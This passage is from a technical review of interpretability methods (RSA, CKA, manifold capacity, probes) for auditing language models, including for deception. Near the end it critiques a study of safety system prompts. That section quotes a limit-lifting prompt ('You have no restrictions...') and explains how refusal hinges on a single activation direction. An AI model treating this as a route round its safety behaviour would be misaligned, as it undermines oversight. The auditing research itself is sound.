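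The comparison with brains gave the same result. Dujmović and colleagues used recordings from macaque visual cortex to position a small white patch in each image, so that categories with more similar responses had patches closer together. A network that relied on the patch alone matched the monkeys' distance table as well as a network trained on ordinary images did.

In both experiments, the researchers had copied the positions from the system they wanted to match, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Their last experiment is the most worrying because they chose the positions without using the brain data. They returned to the images from the 2008 comparison of humans and monkeys and placed the pixels by hand according to an ordinary classification, with animate categories near one another and faces nearer to other faces than to bodies. The resulting network matched human brain responses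 as well as a network trained on natural images did, while random positions gave a significantly lower score. Any feature that follows the same hierarchy, such as colour or texture, could have a similar effect.

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether such confounds explain published results. Ordinary photographs rarely contain a clue as reliable as the pixel they used. But a follow-up paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that the confounds probably do exist in the image sets researchers use.

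### Correcting for a known confound

Dujmović and colleagues defend hypothesis tables as a good use of RSA, because each table represents a definite claim and researchers can compare rival claims. After the padding, the word-counting layer correlates at 0.85 with the honesty table but at 1.00 with a table of length differences, so an auditor who tried both would prefer the length table. Nili and colleagues likewise consider explaining some of the variance a very low bar for a single table.

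Partial correlation goes further by asking how much of the match with honesty remains once length is accounted for. If $D$ is the layer's distance table, $H$ the honesty table and $L$ the length table, then

$$\rho_{DH \cdot L} = \frac{\rho_{DH} - \rho_{DL}\,\rho_{HL}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{DL}^2)(1-\rho_{HL}^2)}}$$

This works for the word-counting layer, whose distances match those in the length table exactly, leaving nothing to correlate with honesty. It works less well for the two-neuron layer from the first table, where $\rho_{DH}$ is 0.67, $\rho_{DL}$ is 0.60 and $\rho_{HL}$ is 0.85, which gives a partial correlation of only 0.38. The correction removes much of a real match because honesty and length are correlated in the data.

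The opposite error is also possible. A neuron could be on for statements of more than ten words and off for shorter ones. After the padding, its distance table would be identical to the honesty table, so both would correlate at 0.85 with the length table, and their partial correlation would be 1.00. Partial correlation removes a confound only in the form the researcher specified. Here the length table contains differences in word count, while the neuron responds to a threshold, so the neuron passes the correction even though it detects only length.

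Better stimuli avoid both errors. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples are red and the unripe ones green, a response to colour looks like a response to ripeness. Using a variety that can be green when ripe solves the problem. In the paper's notation, $s$ is the feature of interest (ripeness), $n$ is the other feature (colour) and $r$ is the neural response. The relevant quantity is the conditional mutual information $I(s;r \mid n)$, which measures how much the response reveals about ripeness among apples of the same colour. If colour determines ripeness, this is zero for every response, and no analysis of the existing data can distinguish a response to ripeness from a response to colour.

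In the car seller example, the equivalent is to collect long honest statements and short deceptive ones. But Dujmović and colleagues emphasise that the confounds in complex stimuli are usually unknown and may run through the whole dataset, and they know of no statistical method that completely removes such confounds. They recommend testing on a wider variety of datasets and running controlled experiments whenever a conclusion depends on the mechanism.

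### Changing one property at a time

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, turned controlled changes into a version of RSA. Their Counterfactual RSA compares two models, $A$ and $B$. It keeps $A$'s distance table for the original inputs, but for $B$ it measures the distance from each original input to an altered version of every other input:

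$$D^{B,g}_{ij} = d\big(f_B(x_i),\, f_B(g(x_j))\big), \qquad i \ne j$$

Here $f_B(x)$ is model $B$'s activation for input $x$, $g$ is the alteration and $d$ is the distance. If the correlation with $A$'s table drops, the agreement between the models depended on something the alteration changed.

If two models only count words, replacing each of the seller's statements with one of the same length but the opposite honesty leaves the score between them at 1. This correctly indicates that their agreement had nothing to do with honesty. The replacements are hard to write, since any new wording may introduce another difference. Keeping the words and changing the facts in the prompt doesn't fully solve this, because the activations may carry traces of the prompt, as with the probes trained on instructed deception.

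Wu and Khosla applied the method to 16 language models, from BERT-style models and GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Changing the logical scope of a sentence had by far the largest effect. The average score fell from 0.43 to 0.18 when one model was given "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and the other was given the same sentence with "A person" in place of "Nobody". Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", made hardly any difference, and neither did changing the order of events or the nesting of clauses.

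They conclude that agreement on those sentences rests largely on shared words. The models may still distinguish the two versions, because the method leaves out the diagonal, which holds the distance between each sentence and its altered version. If the swap moves every sentence a little, and different sentences are already far apart, the score will barely change even when both models encode the swap perfectly. An auditor should therefore also check the diagonal distances before concluding that a distinction is absent.

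Further tests showed that word choice is only part of the explanation. Paraphrasing one model's sentences lowered the average score only from 0.47 to 0.44, but scrambling their words lowered it to 0.22. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched better than paraphrases, so the effect of sentence structure develops in later layers. The two models' distance tables still had a correlation of 0.31 when both models read lists of invented words with no sentence structure, so a high score doesn't require meaning.

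### Agreement among near neighbours

An ordinary RSA score combines large and small distances. In a typical text collection, most pairs of sentences are about different topics, so two models can get a high score just because both separate cooking from football. An honest and a deceptive answer to the same question would probably be much closer together than sentences on different topics.

Wu and Khosla's second method, Neighborhood-Weighted RSA, gives more weight to close pairs. If $u_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ are the ranks of the same pair's distance in the two models, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of that pair, the score is

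$$\frac{\sum W_{ij}\,(u_{ij}-\bar{u})(v_{ij}-\bar{v})}{\sqrt{\sum W_{ij}\,(u_{ij}-\bar{u})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum W_{ij}\,(v_{ij}-\bar{v})^2}}$$

where $\bar{u}$ and $\bar{v}$ are weighted averages and each sum covers every pair once. In the simplest version, a pair has a weight of 1 if either input is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise. When $k$ includes all the inputs, the result is ordinary RSA.

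On web text, the average score across pairs of models was about 0.53 for all distances, 0.31 when neighbourhoods covered 20% of the inputs, and 0.10 when they covered 0.5%. The formula does not always give lower scores for smaller neighbourhoods. In a synthetic example where two representations have the same arrangement within each class but place the classes differently, the local score is 1.00 and the global score is 0.14.

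The method's selection of pairs could still account for part of the drop. It keeps a pair that is close in one model and distant in the other, but drops a pair that is distant in both. This discards cases where the models agree, so the local score would be lower even if the models disagreed equally at every distance. A null distribution that assumes equal disagreement at every distance would show how much of the gap is real. Until that comparison is made, the safest reading for an auditor is that a high global score is weak evidence that two models make the same fine distinctions.

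Grouping sentences by linguistic properties instead of distance gave a different result. The average score was 0.50 among sentences with nearly the same meaning, slightly above the 0.48 for a varied sample, and 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form. So similarity of topic or meaning doesn't by itself make agreement collapse. Wu and Khosla point out that sentences can share a linguistic property without being neighbours in the activations.

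### The same distances from different neurons

RSA with Euclidean distances, like CKA, ignores rotations, so two networks can have identical distance tables but produce those distances differently. Bertram and colleagues describe this as decoding alignment without encoding alignment, meaning that the same information is available from the whole population of neurons but is distributed differently across individual neurons.

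To measure the second kind, the method treats each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to all the stimuli. It therefore compares columns of the activation matrix, whereas RSA compares rows. It uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which finds the matching between two clouds of points that best preserves the distances within each cloud. This doesn't require knowing in advance which neuron in one network corresponds to which in the other.

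In their experiment with specialised and ordinary digit-recognition networks, this measure detected the difference that CKA missed. Its average similarity score was 0.958 between ordinary networks and 0.502 between ordinary and specialised ones. For the same comparisons, RSA gave 0.958 and 0.961, and a score based on Procrustes distance gave 0.950 and 0.941. Neither change was significant. The training penalty had pushed neurons into clusters, so it isn't surprising that a measure of how neurons cluster detected the difference. The specialised networks' lower accuracy on blurred images is better evidence that the difference matters.

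Bertram and colleagues also examined recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice. Comparing a well-chosen 5% of the neurons with the full population gave close to the maximum score on RSA and similar measures. On RSA and CKA, a random selection did nearly as well. A high score can therefore reflect a small part of a network and give no information about the rest.

An auditor who wants to show that a distinction is present in the activations doesn't need to know which neurons carry it. That matters more for a claim that two models work in the same way, or that an update has left a mechanism intact. But a rotation that later layers undo would change the neuron-based measure without changing the network's behaviour. The measure is also harder to apply to Transformers. Bertram and colleagues had to treat each combination of token and activation coordinate as a neuron to apply their method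 to an image Transformer, and they draw no conclusions about how such networks organise their neurons.

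## Manifold capacity and the prediction of generalisation failures

RSA uses labels to define which inputs should be close together, whereas manifold capacity uses them to sort inputs into groups and measures how easily a flat boundary could separate the groups' activations. The theory comes from statistical physics, and SueYeon Chung, of Harvard and the Flatiron Institute, has done most of the work on it with collaborators. Their boldest claim is that such measures can predict where a network will fail, using only data on which it does well.

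### Two points per dimension

A perceptron is a linear classifier. If it has $N$ weights and its boundary passes through the origin, the number of ways it can label $P$ points is

$$C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

provided that the points are in general position, meaning that no $N$ or fewer of them are linearly dependent. Thomas Cover published this result in 1965. It explains why a linear probe could fit all sixteen labellings of the four sentences in the earlier example. The probe had three weights and a constant, which counts as a fourth weight, and $C(4,4) = 16$. Had the four points been in a plane, the count would have been at most $C(4,3) = 14$.

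When $P = 2N$, the perceptron can fit exactly half of all labellings. With 100 weights, it can fit almost any labelling of 150 points, half of the labellings of 200, and fewer than one in a thousand labellings of 250. The transition becomes sharper as $N$ grows, so the capacity of a perceptron is two points per dimension.

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, extended this from points to whole clouds. Their term "manifold" refers to all the activations that one object produces as its position, size or lighting changes. The classifier now has to put each cloud entirely on one side of the boundary. If every cloud spans $D$ dimensions, the capacity $\alpha$, in clouds per dimension, satisfies

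$$\frac{2}{1+2D} \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; 2$$

The upper limit applies when the clouds shrink to points. At the lower limit, they extend indefinitely in all $D$ directions, so the boundary must run parallel to all of them. This uses up $D$ dimensions per cloud and leaves $N - PD$ in which to separate $P$ points. Setting $P = 2(N - PD)$ gives the left-hand side. For $D = 20$ the limits are 0.049 and 2, so capacity depends heavily on the clouds' size and shape. *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015) solved the case of balls. The 2017 theory covers any shape, but assumes that the clouds have random orientations and that each receives a random label, much as each word type does in a control task.

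### The critical dimension

A real network has a fixed number of neurons and classes, so researchers can't keep adding clouds until separation fails. Instead, they reduce the number of dimensions by projecting the activations onto many random $n$-dimensional subspaces, and check how often a linear boundary still separates the classes. The critical dimension $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest $n$ at which separation succeeds at least half the time, and the capacity is $\alpha = P/N_{\text{crit}}$ for $P$ classes.

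The three-neuron layer from the first section shows what this adds to a probe. If we project its centered activations onto a single random direction, the true and false sentences fall on opposite sides of zero 46% of the time, while the sentences about Paris and those about gold do so only 12% of the time. A linear probe separates both pairs perfectly, but activations differ more between true and false sentences than between the two topics, so more random projections separate true from false.

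Checking thousands of projections is slow, so in practice researchers use a formula. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, apply it to two classes as follows:

1. Multiply each activation by its label, +1 or −1.
2. Draw a random vector $t$ whose coordinates are independent standard normal numbers.
3. Find the point closest to $t$ among all sums of the signed activations with non-negative weights. These sums form a cone.
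4. Square the length of that closest point, and average over many draws of $t$. The result approximates the critical dimension.

For two perpendicular activations with opposite labels, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Each of its two coordinates contributes ½ on average, because $t$ is negative in that coordinate half the time, and the closest point then has a zero there. The critical dimension is therefore 1 and the capacity is 2, which agrees with Cover's result.

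A class's anchor point is the average of its activations, using the weights from the closest sum in step 3, and it changes with $t$. An ordinary average weights all activations equally, but anchor points often include activations near a possible boundary and rarely or never include those deep inside a cloud.

### What determines the critical dimension

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, use a framework called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), which breaks the critical dimension into three measures of the anchor points:

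$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \cdot D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}$$

The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which a class's anchor points vary. The effective radius $R$ is the size of that variation relative to the distance of the class's centre from the origin. The utility $\Psi$, between 0 and 1, indicates how efficiently compressing the classes has made them separable.

For two classes with $D = 20$ and $\Psi = 0.8$, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is $40/(0.8 \times 1.25) = 40$ when $R = 2$ and $40/(0.8 \times 5) = 10$ when $R = 0.5$. The tighter classes remain separable in a quarter as many random dimensions, so their capacity is 0.2 instead of 0.05. Halving $D$ would halve the critical dimension in either case. When the radius is small, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is close to $PDR^2/\Psi$, so for a given utility, halving the radius offsets a fourfold increase in dimension. *Neural Population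 Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) describes the same trade-off, in which capacity stays constant as long as $R\sqrt{D}$ does.

Utility, $\Psi$, is harder to picture. It is defined to make the formula exact, so it absorbs whatever the dimension and radius leave unexplained. Suppose that two unrelated classes keep shrinking. Their critical dimension levels off near 1, the value for two points, while $R^{-2}$ continues to grow, so $\Psi$ must fall. With $D = 20$ and $R = 0.01$, $\Psi$ would be about 0.004. Low utility therefore suggests that a network has compressed its classes far more than necessary.

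### Forecasting failure on new classes

Chou and colleagues asked whether measurements on familiar data could predict which networks would handle unfamiliar classes. They trained image networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with architectures such as ResNet, VGG and DenseNet. For each architecture they varied the learning rate, the penalty on large weights, the random seed and the training algorithm. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and scored between 88% and 95% on the test images.

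They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100, none of which occur in CIFAR-10. They used the probe's test accuracy as the measure of generalisation, and it varied widely even among networks with nearly the same CIFAR-10 accuracy. They correlated this measure with a range of candidate markers, all computed from CIFAR-10 alone.

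Effective dimension, utility and the participation ratio of each class strongly predicted performance on the new classes for every architecture, and networks with lower values did worse. CIFAR-10 accuracy, the sparsity of the activations and the covariance between neurons correlated only weakly and inconsistently with that performance. The results were similar for networks of different depths, for both training algorithms, and when the new classes came from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The markers worked about as well on training images as on test images.

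When the test images showed the original ten classes with noise, fog or blur-like distortions, CIFAR-10 accuracy was the best predictor of failure, though not always a good one. A low effective dimension is therefore a sign that a model may fail on new classes, but not that it may fail on unusual inputs in general.

### The test on published ImageNet models

For a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues used 20 architectures from PyTorch's model library, each with two published sets of weights. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet, so most users would choose it. The researchers predicted that one set would transfer better than the other if its effective dimension and utility were both higher by more than the measurement error. They checked these predictions by training linear probes on nine other image datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

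The table shows five of the architectures. Arrows run from the older weights to the newer ones.

| Architecture | Effective dimension | Utility | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Aircraft accuracy (%) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet Y (1.6GF) | 11.06 → 8.60 | 0.933 → 0.909 | 77.95 → 80.88 | 42.75 → 25.86 | 8 of 9 |
| MobileNet V3 Large | 13.07 → 10.06 | 0.956 → 0.924 | 74.04 → 75.27 | 41.60 → 34.86 | 7 of 9 |
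| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 9.19 → 10.59 | 0.914 → 0.925 | 78.47 → 81.60 | 27.64 → 28.03 | 8 of 9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 9.56 → 6.49 | 0.947 → 0.888 | 85.15 → 88.06 | 45.48 → 55.84 | 4 of 9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 9.89 → 8.32 | 0.946 → 0.907 | 85.71 → 88.55 | 46.91 → 55.17 | 1 of 9 |

The method produced predictions for 14 of the 20 architectures, and 92 of the 126 predictions were correct (73%). Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time across all 20 architectures, and about a third of the time on those 14. The choice of weights can make a large difference. RegNet Y's newer weights, for example, scored three points higher than the older ones on ImageNet but 17 points lower on aircraft.

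However, this is weaker evidence than 126 independent predictions would be. The markers favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing the older set would have been right 85 times out of 126 (67%). The markers' seven extra successes all come from Wide ResNet, the one architecture for which they favoured the newer set. Nobody would have known in advance to always choose the older set, and the markers gave mostly correct predictions without any data from the new tasks. But eight of the 14 architectures belong to the RegNet family, and a shared change in training methods may have caused both the lower dimension and the poorer transfer of the newer weights.

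The predictions were also much better for convolutional networks (80 of 99) than for the three vision Transformers (12 of 27). This matters for audits because today's language models are Transformers, but three architectures are too few to show that the marker fails on Transformers generally.

Other geometric markers, alone or in pairs, were right between 62% and 76% of the time. They included the participation ratio and the average distance within a class, which are much easier to compute. The results therefore support the idea that over-compressed classes are a bad sign more strongly than they support GLUE in particular. The difference between the two sets of weights also mattered less when Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on flowers or cars. Both versions reached similar accuracy, though networks starting from the older weights sometimes learned faster at first.

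### Why higher capacity can mean worse transfer

According to the formula, a lower effective dimension reduces $N_{\text{crit}}$ and so raises capacity. Yet it also predicts failure, because capacity describes only the classes used to compute it, and variation that is a nuisance for those classes may be essential for others.

When a network learns to distinguish cats from dogs, training may remove differences among cats, because those differences make the cloud of cat activations larger and harder to separate from the dog activations. A probe later trained to distinguish Persian from Siamese cats needs those same differences. It has much more to use if the cat activations vary in 20 directions than if they vary in two, and no probe can succeed if all cats have the same activations.

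Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, provide more direct evidence because they varied how strongly training reshaped a network's features. As they increased this setting, accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved, while probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 improved at first and then dropped sharply at the highest values. Capacity computed on the CIFAR-100 classes fell along with probe accuracy, so it was a good guide to performance on the classes it was computed for.

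The 2026 study suggests that low dimension and low utility indicate that a network relies on shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. This is plausible, since a network that relies on a few cues has less need to represent anything else. But the study did not test whether its low-dimension networks used more shortcuts than the other networks.

Untrained networks have very high dimension and generalise badly, so comparing dimension makes sense only between networks that have learned the original task about equally well. When the classes stay the same, a falling critical dimension is usually a good sign. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to succeed on test data only much later. Depending on the task and architecture, roughly 5% to 50% of the total fall in critical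 dimension on the test data happened before test accuracy started to rise.

The same study found the opposite pattern in a well-known case of grokking on handwritten digits. Early in training, the critical dimension rose and the accuracy of a linear probe fell, so the representation was getting worse. The network eventually reached about 80% test accuracy, compared with nearly 98% for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The delay in generalisation disappeared when the researchers used normal starting weights and more than 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. An auditor who saw only the late rise in test accuracy might have thought the network had found a better solution, when it was recovering from a poor training setup.

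### Separable but unused: prompting

*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied manifold capacity to language models that classified sentences by emotion (joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise). Some prompts listed the categories in an instruction, and others contained worked examples.

With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples were in the prompt. Random guessing would score 0.2. Capacity at the final layer hardly changed, and even in the worst runs it was higher than with the instruction prompt, which was usually more accurate. The emotions were well separated in the activations, but the model's output layer did not convert them into the right words.

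Something similar happened when the examples used shuffled category names, such as "anger" for every joyful sentence. Capacity was about the same as with the correct names, but the model didn't learn the new names and didn't reliably use the old ones either. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that performance depends on both how separable the classes are and how well the output layer aligns with them, and that capacity measures only separability. High capacity, like a successful probe, therefore doesn't show that the model uses the distinction.

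Capacity also depended on the task the model was doing. In a second experiment, each sentence had separate labels for emotion, topic and intent. Examples of one task raised capacity for the other two in the middle layers but lowered it in the final layers, as if the model had discarded information it didn't need for its answer. Low capacity at the last layer is therefore weak evidence that an earlier layer didn't distinguish the labels.

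### Separable for a moment: reasoning traces

Chun and colleagues tracked capacity over the course of a model's written reasoning. Their main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, evaluated nested logical expressions like "(True and False) or (True xor True)" but longer, with 31 steps each. It answered 254 of 256 correctly when it could write out the steps, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately.

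For each step, they sorted the 256 activations at a given point in the text by whether that step's correct answer was true or false, and computed the capacity of the two groups. Capacity peaked just before the model wrote the answer, then quickly fell close to a random baseline. It peaked again, at a lower level, when a later step needed the answer. By contrast, the accuracy of linear probes stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two steps.

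The pattern also appeared in two other models and in a more natural task, where the model read a description of an applicant and checked criteria such as a minimum age or income. Capacity for the earlier answers still rose when the prompt made the model replace the relevant line with asterisks, so the pattern did not depend on the model repeating those answers.

Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the information is still there, and high capacity as a sign that it is ready for use. A simpler explanation may be enough. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it can stay high while the gap between two groups narrows, whereas capacity falls as the gap narrows. In the three-neuron layer, a probe classifies truth and topic equally well, although truth remains separable after random projection almost four times as often as topic does.

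Their other evidence for readiness is a correlation of 0.723 between a step's capacity and the attention it receives from the later step that uses its answer. They suggest that the model attends more to answers that are still separable. But they measured capacity at the later step, where attention could already have copied the answer, so attention may have produced the separability instead.

Whichever explanation is right, an auditor would have to choose carefully where in the text to measure capacity. If a model distinguishes honest from deceptive answers in the same temporary way, capacity for that distinction might be high when the model selects what to write. A few sentences later, it could be near the baseline, even though a probe could still recover the distinction.

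### Capacity as a test for a hidden distinction

Chou and colleagues forecast failure on new classes using only the labels of the original task, with no examples of the failure. That would be an advantage in an audit, but nobody has an equivalent list of classes for a general-purpose language model, and Chou and colleagues describe the extension to language as an open challenge. An auditor could instead compute capacity for a suspected distinction, with honest answers in one cloud and deceptive answers in the other, but this requires the same scarce labelled examples that probes need.

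Capacity also averages over random projections, so it can be low even when a probe is perfect. The updated model has fifty ordinary directions of variance 1 and one new neuron, whose activation is $+a$ on deceptive transcripts and $-a$ on honest ones. A probe on that neuron is perfect for any positive $a$. If the ordinary directions are normally distributed and there are 1,000 transcripts, the critical dimension is about 29 when $a = 2$ but about 48 when $a = 0.5$. In the second case, a projection that discards more than a few of the 51 dimensions usually destroys the separation. The capacity is then only about 0.04, and an auditor could easily conclude that the model barely represents the distinction.

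A comparison with random labels prevents that mistake. By Cover's formula, a random labelling of 1,000 points in general position has an expected critical dimension of 500, whatever the representation. Shuffled labels would almost never be separable in the 51 dimensions available, so a critical dimension of 48 is strong evidence that the labels correspond to something in the activations.

Chun and colleagues count it as an advantage that their measure needs no training procedure or train/test split, because this removes choices that can make a probe look better than it is. Without a split, however, there is no check on new data. Their 256 activations have thousands of dimensions, so some boundary would separate almost any labelling of them. Random labels would have a capacity of about 2/128, or 0.016, and only the excess over that figure is informative. In the three-neuron layer, the topic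 labels remain separable after projection onto one direction no more often than the average of all sixteen labellings. They therefore look like random labels by this test, although the second neuron distinguishes the topics perfectly.

The number of inputs matters too. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) predicts that the effective dimension of a point cloud grows with the logarithm of the number of samples. Going from 50 to 500 samples per class could therefore raise it by about 60% without any change in the network. Chou and colleagues used 50 samples per class throughout, and an auditor comparing two models would also need to use the same number for both.

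Label errors damage capacity more than they damage a probe's accuracy, because capacity requires every point to be on the correct side. If 20 of the 1,000 transcripts had the wrong label, the clouds for $a = 2$ would probably not be separable even in all 51 dimensions, whereas a probe on the new neuron would still agree with 98% of the labels. Confounds such as answer length can inflate both capacity and a probe's accuracy.

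## Safety instructions in 17 language models: alignment scores against probes

In September 2026, Usama and Chang, whose bound on CKA came up earlier, used CKA and linear probes to study how system prompts affect activations in language models. Safety instructions changed the activations very little as measured by CKA, yet a probe could identify the type of instruction from any layer. Usama and Chang concluded that models encode safety instructions but don't deeply act on them, which would help explain why users can get around them. The measurements are useful, but they support only a weaker conclusion.

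### Twenty prompts, one set of queries

The study covered 17 chat models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the same 100 queries under 20 system prompts, four from each of five categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." |
| Safety | "You must always refuse requests related to violence, hacking, or illegal activities." |
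| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." |

One of the minimal prompts is empty and serves as the baseline. One of the safety prompts is permissive: "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely."

Usama and Chang compared the activations of each query's tokens (words or parts of words) with and without the system prompt, so each row of the matrix represents one token rather than a whole input. They counted a layer as affected if its average CKA with the baseline was below 0.95. Persona prompts affected 50.3% of layers on average, safety prompts 7.3% and minimal prompts 4.9%. The difference between safety and minimal prompts was not statistically significant.

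| Model | Layers | Affected by persona prompts (%) | Affected by safety prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 31.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80 | 33.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 81.5 | 9.1 |

In the Llama model, a persona affected about 65 of the 80 layers, and a safety instruction affected about seven. Usama and Chang also compared the layer-by-layer CKA scores of the restrictive safety prompts with those of the permissive one. The mean correlation was 0.997, from which they inferred that restrictive and permissive instructions use nearly identical computational pathways.

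The probe was a logistic regression classifier that predicted the prompt's category from the difference between the activations with the prompt and the baseline activations. Its mean accuracy was 97.8% across the 14 smaller models. It exceeded 85% at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing.

### A shift that CKA ignores

A model encodes a distinction if a classifier can recover it from the activations. It restructures a representation if it changes how the inputs, here the tokens of a query, lie relative to one another. A hypothetical two-neuron layer shows how a model can encode a distinction without restructuring the representation. The restrictive prompt adds 4 to the second neuron's activation on every token, and the permissive prompt subtracts 4.

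| Token | Baseline | Restrictive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | (1, 0) | (1, 4) | (1, −4) |
| this | (3, 1) | (3, 5) | (3, −3) |
| lock | (5, −1) | (5, 3) | (5, −5) |

Centering removes the shift, so CKA with the baseline is exactly 1 for both prompts. A probe on the second neuron can distinguish all three conditions. If a later neuron triggers a refusal whenever the second neuron exceeds 2, the model refuses only under the restrictive prompt, so the instruction changes its behavior without any restructuring at this layer.

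Refusal in real models can work similarly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues made chat models refuse harmless requests by adding one vector at every token position of a single layer. This leaves CKA at that layer at 1. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding a refusal direction generally raises refusal rates, though the size of the increase varies widely between model families. The choice of direction also influenced whether the model cited safety or a lack of knowledge as its reason for refusing.

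Usama and Chang use the refusal direction to explain why a safety prompt needs to change the geometry so little. That is plausible, but it also means that a small change in geometry can produce a large change in behaviour. *Representation biases* (2025) makes a related point with a network that had to classify inputs by an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%, although the network needed both equally for its output.

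Usama and Chang checked CKA against Procrustes distance, and the two measures agreed, with a correlation of 0.99. But Procrustes distance normally uses centered activations too, so it would miss the same shifts. Cosine similarity between the two sets of activations can detect a common shift if they aren't centered first, and its correlation with CKA was only 0.03. Usama and Chang expected this because cosine similarity doesn't capture relations between tokens, but the low correlation could also come from shifts that CKA discards.

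The probe, by contrast, worked on differences from the baseline, where a common shift is easy to find. The model's later layers have no copy of the baseline activations to subtract, so the probe's task may have been easier than theirs.

### Equal distances in opposite directions

The correlation of 0.997 compares two sets of distances from a baseline. Two towns can both be ten miles from London and lie on opposite sides of it. With CKA, opposite movements even tend to produce the same score. Suppose that the restrictive prompt changes the centered activations $X$ by a small amount $E$, and the permissive prompt changes them by $-E$. The Gram matrix then changes by

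$$\Delta_\pm = \pm\,(XE^\top + EX^\top) + EE^\top$$

The last term is negligible when $E$ is small, so reversing $E$ reverses $\Delta$. The drop in CKA depends on the square of $\Delta$, so it stays almost the same. For example, in a layer with two uncorrelated directions of equal variance, stretching one by 10% gives a CKA of 0.996 and shrinking it by 10% gives 0.995. If two prompts had opposite effects at every layer, their profiles could still correlate almost perfectly.

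The profiles might also be similar because some layers bring in more information from earlier text than others, whether or not that text concerns safety. The natural null distribution is the correlation between the profiles of unrelated prompts, such as a safety instruction and the physics professor prompt. Researchers can check whether two prompts move the activations the same way by computing the cosine between their average shifts, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones.

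*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested eight 7B chat models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, matched in format and length, with and without safety prompts. The models' activations already separated harmful from harmless questions without a safety prompt. Adding one usually moved the activations for both kinds of question in a direction associated with refusal, but did not noticeably improve the separation. One model, orca-2, complied with harmful questions 54% of the time without a safety prompt and 2% with Llama 2's official one, while its refusals of harmless questions rose from 0% to 4%.

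They then trained prompts to move harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. When they started from the same Llama 2 prompt, this training lowered compliance with a separate set of harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4%.

Opposite instructions also differ in their effects on behaviour. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with prompts that emphasised either refusing or answering. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well a model distinguishes unsafe from safe requests ($d'$) from its general reluctance to refuse ($c$). If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe ones it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, then

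$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The average $c$ was 0.302 under the "refuse" prompts and 0.553 under the "answer" prompts, and it was lower under the "refuse" prompts in all 13 models. At these averages, a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, close to the average, would refuse 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under the "refuse" prompts, compared with 74% and 4% under the "answer" prompts. The "answer" prompts called for direct answers only when safe, so they were milder than "You have no restrictions".

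Both studies included Qwen 2.5 72B. Its CKA profiles for restrictive and permissive prompts correlated at 0.998, yet it was more likely to refuse under Gupta and Tanwisuth's "refuse" prompts than under their "answer" prompts.

### Nineteen prompts or five categories

The probe's dataset had 1,900 samples, from 100 queries under each of the 19 non-empty prompts. Usama and Chang say they used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the samples and tests on the rest, in rotation. If they assigned samples to folds at random, each training set had about 80 samples from each prompt and each test set had about 20. The probe could then have learned to recognise the 19 prompts without learning anything that safety instructions have in common.

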